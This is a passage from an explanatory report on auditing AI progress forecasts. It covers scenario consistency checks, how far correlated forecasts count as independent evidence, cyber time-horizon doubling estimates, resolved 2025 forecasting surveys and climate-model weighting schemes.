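That much doubt is defensible, because the Direct Approach assumes that an AI which can write a convincing scientific paper can also do the science, and that scaling laws hold far beyond the sizes at which researchers have measured them. Partly because of the forecasters' comments during the tournament, Hadshar thinks they would very likely reject the model's assumptions.

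Some of the gap also comes from the definition. An AI system could automate science without making the world economy grow 15% in a year. For AGI, which the survey defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 and experts gave 25%. With those figures, the limits for the Direct Approach rise to about 25% and 38%.

Disbelief in the model therefore explains more of the gap than inconsistency does. But the superforecasters' $35 million for 2024 was already too low when they submitted it, since GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate. They also did badly on AI benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that they gave the actual outcomes on four benchmarks an average probability of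 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, most of them not about AI, individual forecasters also did no better than a simple extrapolation of the trend. This is slight evidence for Epoch AI's defaults, which extrapolate past trends, though the institute found almost no link between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

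### Checking published scenarios

Scenarios usually have no probabilities to check, but an auditor can check whether the states combined in each scenario are consistent. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that UK departments can use to test their policies. For the original 2023 set, the office chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It tested every outcome against every other and removed the implausible combinations, and experts chose five of the remaining 13. Testing outcomes in pairs catches direct contradictions but can miss cases where several weak influences add up, which is why cross-impact balance analysis sums them.

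The 2026 set scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5. Two of its scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, score 1 for capability. In both, limits on compute help to slow progress after 2028, so compute and capability fit together. But Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2, and a lower score means more harm from misuse and malfunctions. In the three-factor example, slow capability growth always reduced misuse. It doesn't in Open Frontier because that scenario includes a factor missing from the example, access to models. Its open models have nearly caught up with closed ones, and attackers generally gain more from them than defenders do.

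Open Frontier combines scarce compute, caused by geopolitical conflict, with low prices and competition among many companies and countries at the frontier. These conditions are in tension because scarcity would normally favour whoever already owns the chips. The scenario's explanation is that businesses turn to open models that need less compute, but this covers only running AI, not training it. The conditions could still coexist if frontier progress slows enough for others to catch up with little compute, and MIRI's high estimates of catch-up algorithmic progress suggest that they could.

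A third scenario, Augmented Growth, comes closer to pairing slow compute with an unchanged capability trend. AI progress continues until systems can automate most of a remote worker's tasks, but humans stay involved in most of those tasks, partly because compute is limited. If chips are too scarce to run the systems widely, they may also be too scarce for ever larger training runs. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, capability growth would then slow.

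At least two assumptions would make Augmented Growth consistent. Developers could reserve chips for training and ration customers' access, or algorithms could keep improving regardless of compute. The choice matters for a misuse forecast because rationing would also restrict criminals who rent access, while better algorithms would let criminals do more with whatever chips they have.

Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They expect growth in the compute used for reasoning training to slow by 2026, as that compute approaches the total available for training. They also consider continued rapid progress plausible. The two views are consistent only if something else sustains progress, such as growth in total compute or better algorithms. They note that nobody knows how much algorithmic progress itself depends on compute.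 Anyone using the "continues" scenario therefore has to make an assumption about that dependence, and should use the same assumption in any misuse forecast built on the scenario.

The dates need checking too. In that scenario, AI systems in 2030 can do many digital tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. The paper cites a doubling time of seven months for software tasks. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026, which is 7.2 doublings short of a month. At seven months each, those doublings would take until spring 2030, which is consistent with the scenario. At METR's doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, they would take until late 2027. If the faster trend holds, the "continues" scenario describes a slowdown, at least for software.

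A combination that looks inconsistent can be temporary. Fast compute growth with slow capability growth fails in the three-factor example because investors lose interest. In the Plateau scenario from *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, AI stops improving much while there is still room to scale. US investment then stalls, which moves the scenario towards slow growth in both compute and capability, which is a consistent combination.

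### Consistent but wrong

The Plateau scenario is consistent with itself, but it has a "data wall" limiting progress by 2026, when models still fail at basic reasoning. METR was still adding longer time horizons to its chart in May 2026. All the scenarios in a set can pass every check and still be wrong, because the checks only compare forecasts with one another and with known limits.

The checks also can't detect a scenario that was left out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three views of AI (overhyped, a normal technology, or a path to systems that act on their own) but analyses global risks mainly under the last two. Even if that analysis is consistent, it leaves open how much misuse there would be if AI capability fell short of expectations.

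Forecasters who copy the same estimate can't contradict one another about it, so their forecasts may pass a consistency check only because they share a source. A conflict between forecasts still proves that at least one of them has to change.

Cross-impact scores have the same problem when the experts who supply them also make the forecasts. An expert who believes that compute determines everything will score its effect on capability at +3, and the analysis will then tend to reject futures in which capability grows without more compute. The surviving combinations look like a separate result but mostly repeat the expert's forecast. It helps to collect the scores before anyone knows which combinations survive, preferably from people who made none of the forecasts, and then to check whether varying the scores changes the survivors. In the three-factor example, changing any one score by a single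 point leaves the same two survivors, so a small bias in one score wouldn't change the result. An expert who was consistently too optimistic or pessimistic would shift many scores at once, so the analyst should also vary several together.

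## Testing whether agreeing forecasts are independent

An auditor also needs to know how much evidence the agreement between forecasts provides, which no consistency check can measure. If the forecasts' errors follow a simple enough pattern, the auditor can calculate this with a short formula.

### The effective number of forecasts

Suppose n forecasts each have an error with variance s², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, r. The average of the forecasts then has an error with variance

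(ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) ÷ n² = s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The first term on the left comes from the n separate variances and the second from the n(n − 1) covariances. The average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this result for experts whose information overlaps and showed that the effective number can never exceed 1/r, no matter how many experts there are.

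| Error correlation | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the earlier example, the forecasts have a shared error of 2 years and separate errors of 1.5 years. The correlation between them is the shared error's fraction of the total variance, 4 ÷ 6.25 = 0.64, so a hundred forecasts provide only as much information as about 1.6 independent ones.

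The formula assumes all the forecasts are equally accurate. Suppose one forecast is typically off by 1 year and another by 2, with a correlation of 0.5. The formula gives a count of 1.3 forecasts, but their average is typically off by 1.3 years, which is worse than the first forecast alone. At this correlation, no weighted average of the two is more accurate than the first.

It also assumes that every pair of forecasts has the same correlation. Suppose that four of five forecasts are near-copies, with a correlation of 0.9, and the fifth is independent of them. The average correlation over all ten pairs is 0.54, so the simple average of the five is as informative as 1.6 independent forecasts. A reader who knows which forecasts are related, and not just the average correlation, can average the four copies first and then give that result and the fifth forecast equal weight, which raises the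 equivalent to 2.1.

### Three language models as forecasters

Measuring r requires many forecasts with known outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports such forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, which resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model received the same instructions and gave one probability per question. Spiro defined the error as the probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

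The error correlations for the three pairs were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The effective number is

3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

so the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. (Spiro's own figure is about 1.3, which doesn't follow from this formula.) The models may have met some of the answers in training, so Spiro also left out 154 questions on which all three had been confidently right. The mean correlation barely changed, at 0.78.

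A correlation of 0.77 doesn't mean that the models share that much bias, because part of it comes from the outcomes. Imagine three people who answer at random, with probabilities scattered around 50% by typically 20 percentage points, on questions of which half resolve yes. Their answers have nothing in common. But when the answer is yes, nearly all their errors are negative, and when it is no, nearly all are positive. The correlation between their errors is

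0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 the variance of their guesses. The figure of 1.2 is still a fair guide to how little someone gains by averaging the three models, since averaging can't remove uncertainty about the event itself. To find out how much of the correlation is peculiar to language models, a researcher would have to calculate the same figure for individual people on the same questions. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but takes those from earlier research.

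Some of the shared error was avoidable. The models' mean squared errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.18, while the combined prediction of Metaculus users scored 0.084, although the users could follow the news. All three models also overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

These were general questions about subjects such as geopolitics, health and the economy. In the part of the study that sorted questions by topic, only 24 concerned technology, so the 0.77 is not an estimate of the correlation between forecasts of AI progress. It is still a reason for caution about the simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' cyber risk model, which were all the same language model, because five versions of one model could well have more closely correlated errors than three models from different companies.

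Spiro also tested whether the models' biases had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Metaculus predictions moved towards the models' answers. But they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models' answers no longer had a statistically significant effect. This result is inconclusive because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured. Detecting one reliably would have required about 500 such questions.

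Language models may have picked up some of their forecasting biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT, Metaculus users overestimated most on largely the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology, both overestimated by 25 percentage points. Five topics are too few to be sure, but if the models did learn these biases from people, a forecaster who asks one for a second opinion may get back a common human mistake.

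### Four estimates of one trend

Nobody has a set of resolved forecasts for most claims about AI, so an auditor usually has to look at how people made their estimates to judge whether they are independent. Research on hacking is a good example, because four estimates of how fast AI's time horizon grows are within a month and a half of one another.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the cyber time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, compares this with a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a cyber doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Sean Peters, a software engineer, had earlier found about 5 months in a self-funded project, *AI task length horizons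 in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025).

| | AISI | METR | Lyptus | Peters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4.7 months | 4.2 months | 5.7 months | about 5 months |
| Models released | late 2024 to early 2026 | from late 2024, without Claude Mythos Preview | 2024 to early 2026 | 2019 to mid-2025 |
| Success rate | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks | its own cyber suite | mostly software | seven cyber benchmarks | five cyber benchmarks |
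| Human times | measured for over a third, experts' estimates for the rest | measured or estimated | estimates calibrated by ten professionals | mostly estimates made with AI help |
| Limit on each attempt | 2.5 million tokens | METR's own | 2 million tokens | 15 or 25 tool calls on hacking puzzles |

(Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and a tool call is one use of a program, such as running a command.)

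AISI, not METR, calculated the figure in the METR column. It used METR's data, with the success rate and starting date from its own analysis. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means one team chose the period for both numbers.

Lyptus and Peters aren't independent sources either. Peters (2025) announced in *Extending cyber task horizons* that he and Jack Payne were reviving his study, with two more benchmarks and time estimates from a professional. He didn't name Lyptus, but its seven benchmarks are exactly his original five plus those two, and he created one of the five, CyBashBench, himself. An auditor should treat the later study as related to the earlier one, and probably as an updated version of it.

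Even so, their agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two figures cover different periods. Peters fitted his trend to models released since 2019, while the 5.7 months covers only those released since 2024. For the whole period since 2019, Lyptus found 9.8 months, nearly twice Peters's figure. Much of the difference comes from the oldest model, GPT-2, released in 2019. Lyptus put its time horizon at 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Projecting Peters's trend back from his 6-minute horizon of mid-2025 gives about a thirtieth of a second. These starting points differ almost a thousandfold, even though the two studies used overlapping tasks and models.

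AISI's estimate has also changed. It was 8 months in November 2025, so the same comparison would have shown much less agreement then.

All four estimates use METR's method and cover many of the same AI systems. Five of the seven models behind Peters's trend appear in Lyptus's list, and AISI describes its selection as only slightly different from METR's.

AISI and Lyptus used different task suites and different experts, so a few odd tasks or one careless set of time estimates probably can't explain why they agree on such fast growth since 2024. The choice between 50% and 80% success doesn't seem to explain it either. A mistake that makes every human time too short by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it lowers all the horizons by that factor. Peters accepts that he may have made this mistake. His times for the hardest puzzles came from the fastest team in each competition,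 which could be why his best models reached a horizon of only 6 minutes when METR's reached about an hour.

An error that affects recent models more than old ones would distort the doubling times, and the cyber studies may share at least two such errors. The first comes from the token limit on each attempt. The Decoder reports that raising the limit from 2 million tokens to 10 million lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. AISI finds that recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so a fixed limit probably makes the doubling times too long. The second comes from training on the test tasks, which Peters considers nearly certain for many of his tasks. If newer models have seen more of the tasks, the doubling times are too short. The two errors have opposite effects, but nobody knows whether they are the same size.

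The agreement also can't show that time horizons measure what matters in an attack. AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises that test only some of the skills a real attacker needs, and all of Peters's longer tasks come from hacking competitions. If AI does much worse against a defended network than on these tasks, none of the cyber estimates will reflect it.

Cyber and software horizons may also grow at similar rates because, as Peters suggests, the same improvements in training drive both. If so, the two trends have a real common cause, and METR's number is good evidence that AI systems are improving generally. But it is still weak evidence that AISI measured the cyber trend correctly, since the doubling time for hacking could be longer or shorter than the 4.2 months for software.

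For some purposes the four don't agree closely. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or 31 months at METR's rate and 42 months at Lyptus's.

### Removing one source at a time

The most direct way to find out whether a result depends on one source is to remove that source and recalculate the result. The analyst drops each source in turn, refits the trend, records the answer and restores the source before dropping the next. If one answer differs greatly from the rest, the source left out of it deserves a closer look.

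When AISI omitted each AI model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend on any single model. The range excludes Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI tested both later, and both were well above the trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so the suite can't measure how much further the model's horizon extends.

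The true doubling time could lie outside the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months, so that range should not be read as the margin of error. Suppose AISI's task times are right for one-minute tasks but double the true time for ten-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. This would stretch the scale by about 11%, so a measured doubling time of 4.7 months would mean a true one of 5.2. Dropping any one model would not reveal this error, because the remaining models' horizons would still be on the stretched scale and the estimates would still cluster around 4.7.

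Such an error is quite possible, because AISI has only a few human times for its six longest tasks. An analyst can look for it by removing tasks instead of models, for example every task that no human has completed under timed conditions. To look for a flaw in the curve that turns results into horizons, the analyst can instead refit the same results with a different curve, as METR did with about a dozen alternatives.

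A test that removes a source also has to remove whatever depends on it. Peters had competition results to base times on for only one of his benchmarks, Cybench. He then used Cybench tasks as reference points to estimate times for his two other sets of hacking puzzles. Deleting the 40 Cybench tasks would leave their influence in the other 150, so a proper test would also re-estimate those times without Cybench.

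Removing estimates one at a time can also miss the influence of near-copies. If an analyst drops Peters from the four estimates, Lyptus still supplies results from the same benchmarks, and vice versa, so each removal seems to change little. The analyst has to remove related sources together, which here leaves AISI as the only cyber estimate.

The same test works on forecasts. If an auditor removes METR's time horizons from the seven forecasts traced earlier, only Kwa's forecast and two of the three methods in the AI Futures Project's August update remain. The seven forecasts therefore can't confirm METR's data.

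### Learning from resolved forecasts

Removal tests show what a result depends on, while comparing forecasts with outcomes can show whether forecasters erred together. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, gathered a useful set of forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, whom it recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

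To compare forecast errors on different scales, the last column below divides the actual gain during the year by the gain the median respondent expected. A figure above 100% means that AI improved faster than expected.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
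| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

Four of the five results exceeded the forecast, which is only weak evidence of a pattern. Five coin tosses give at least four the same way up 37.5% of the time, and two of the four results exceeded the forecast by only a tiny amount.

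An accurate median can also hide shared errors. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3's reported score on FrontierMath was far above the previous record of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The news shifted the forecasts together from too low to too high, yet the overall median of 40% was almost exactly right.

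The respondents' explanations reveal more about dependence than the direction of the misses. Many underestimated Cybench because they expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, which would invite scrutiny. The same belief played a small part in another miss. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", and it did. So a single judgement about how companies report results affected both a capability forecast and a misuse forecast. (The larger cause of the second miss, in Epoch AI's view, was that people underestimated how much AI could help non-experts in biology.)

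The survey also introduced an error that its respondents shared. They were given a combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the actual total was $30.4 billion. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, so the outdated figure could explain about half of the forecast error on a logarithmic scale.

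Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average, across the seven questions for which Epoch AI reports these ranges, 77% of the ranges contained the answer, which suggests that people judged their uncertainty well. But the share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and only 58% for revenue. If the 111 respondents' errors on the revenue question had been independent, a share that low would have been extremely unlikely. The misses were concentrated on particular questions, as happens when people rely on the same information.

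### Why one year isn't enough

Estimating r from a record like this would take far more questions. If two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 over ten questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.86. With a hundred questions, it runs from 0.34 to 0.63. Ten forecasts with a correlation in the second interval would be worth between 1.5 and 2.5 independent ones. With a correlation in the first interval, they could be worth anywhere from about one to all ten, or more than ten if the errors tend to cancel.

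Those calculations treat the questions as independent tests, but questions about a single year of AI progress aren't independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate strongly with those on the other three benchmarks. A new training method can raise all five scores at once, and forecasters who didn't foresee it will then have forecast too low on all five. The effective-number formula also applies to questions. If surprises on the five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.7, the five questions would count as about 1.3 independent ones.

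OpenAI's risk ratings are a small example of the problem. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for weapons, and all three events happened. If the events were independent, these forecasts implied a 12% chance of all three. But OpenAI made all three decisions under its own rules, so the outcomes may all reflect how readily it raises its ratings.

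Another set of forecasts for the same year missed in the opposite direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, compared the group's scenario with events and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development the scenario places two years after its publication would take about three. The group was grading its own scenario, but the result was unfavorable. Seeing only one of the two results might have led an auditor to conclude that forecasters underestimate AI (the Digest survey) or overestimate it (this grading).

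Both sets of forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model still hadn't reached that by the end of the year. Both forecasts could have overestimated progress in coding, or the benchmark itself could have caused the shared error. OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 problems and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A faulty benchmark can make forecasters miss in the same direction even if their reasoning had nothing in common.

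A better record would cover several years and list each forecast's inputs at the time it is made. The auditor could then check whether forecasts that share a source miss together more often than forecasts that don't. That comparison is more informative than the overall direction of the errors, because a surprising year affects both groups.

### What climate scientists do with related models

Climate scientists have faced this problem for longer. Dozens of institutes run climate models, and many borrow code from one another. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy*, compared the models' simulated temperature and rainfall and used the results to arrange the models in a family tree. Models from the same institute or with shared components were mostly on neighbouring branches, and new models closely resembled their predecessors. An average that counts every model equally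 therefore gives the largest families the most influence.

Abramowitz and colleagues (2019) review the remedies in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*. The simplest is to allow each institute one vote, which fails when two institutes use nearly the same code. Another is to keep only a few models that differ from one another. A more flexible scheme gives each model a weight that rises with its accuracy and falls with the number of its near relatives:

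weight of model i ∝ exp(−Dᵢ² ÷ a²) ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² ÷ b²))

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's results and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The sum covers all the other models. The analyst chooses a and b, which set how large a distance has to be before it matters. If a model has one exact copy and no other relatives, the denominator equals 2, so each of the two gets half the weight it would get alone.

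For the cyber trends, an auditor could replace the sum with similarity scores from 0 to 1. For example, Lyptus and Peters might have a similarity of 0.8 with each other and 0.4 each with AISI. If all three are equally accurate, the weights before scaling are 1 ÷ 1.8 = 0.56 for AISI and 1 ÷ 2.2 = 0.45 for each of the others. The weights add up to about 1.5, which is a rough count of the independent sources. The weighted average is 5.1 months, the same as the unweighted average. When estimates are close together, allowing for dependence hardly changes the average, but it should make the auditor much less certain of it.

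Giving similar models less weight can penalise accuracy, since models may agree because they are right. Two accurate climate models must resemble each other because both resemble the real climate. A weighting scheme based only on results would give both less weight and could favour an unusual model that is wrong.

Where observations exist, scientists can test whether agreeing models are independent by comparing their errors instead of their results. Models that share faulty code tend to be wrong in the same places, while models that are right for separate reasons have small errors with little in common. Forecasts of AI in 2030 can't be checked against observations yet, so their similarity scores should be based on shared data, code, models or authors, and never on two forecasts giving the same date. AISI and Lyptus therefore lose some weight for using METR's method but none for arriving at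 similar numbers.

Climate scientists also test whether a weighting scheme works. They treat one model as the real climate, set the weights using its simulated past, and check whether the weighted average of the other models predicts its simulated future better than the plain average does. They have to leave out models closely related to the chosen one, because those would make the test too easy. AI forecasters could similarly set weights using the forecasts that resolved in one year and test them on those that resolved in the next. With so few resolved forecasts, elaborate weights could easily fit one year's chance results, so giving each group of related forecasts one vote is probably safer for now.
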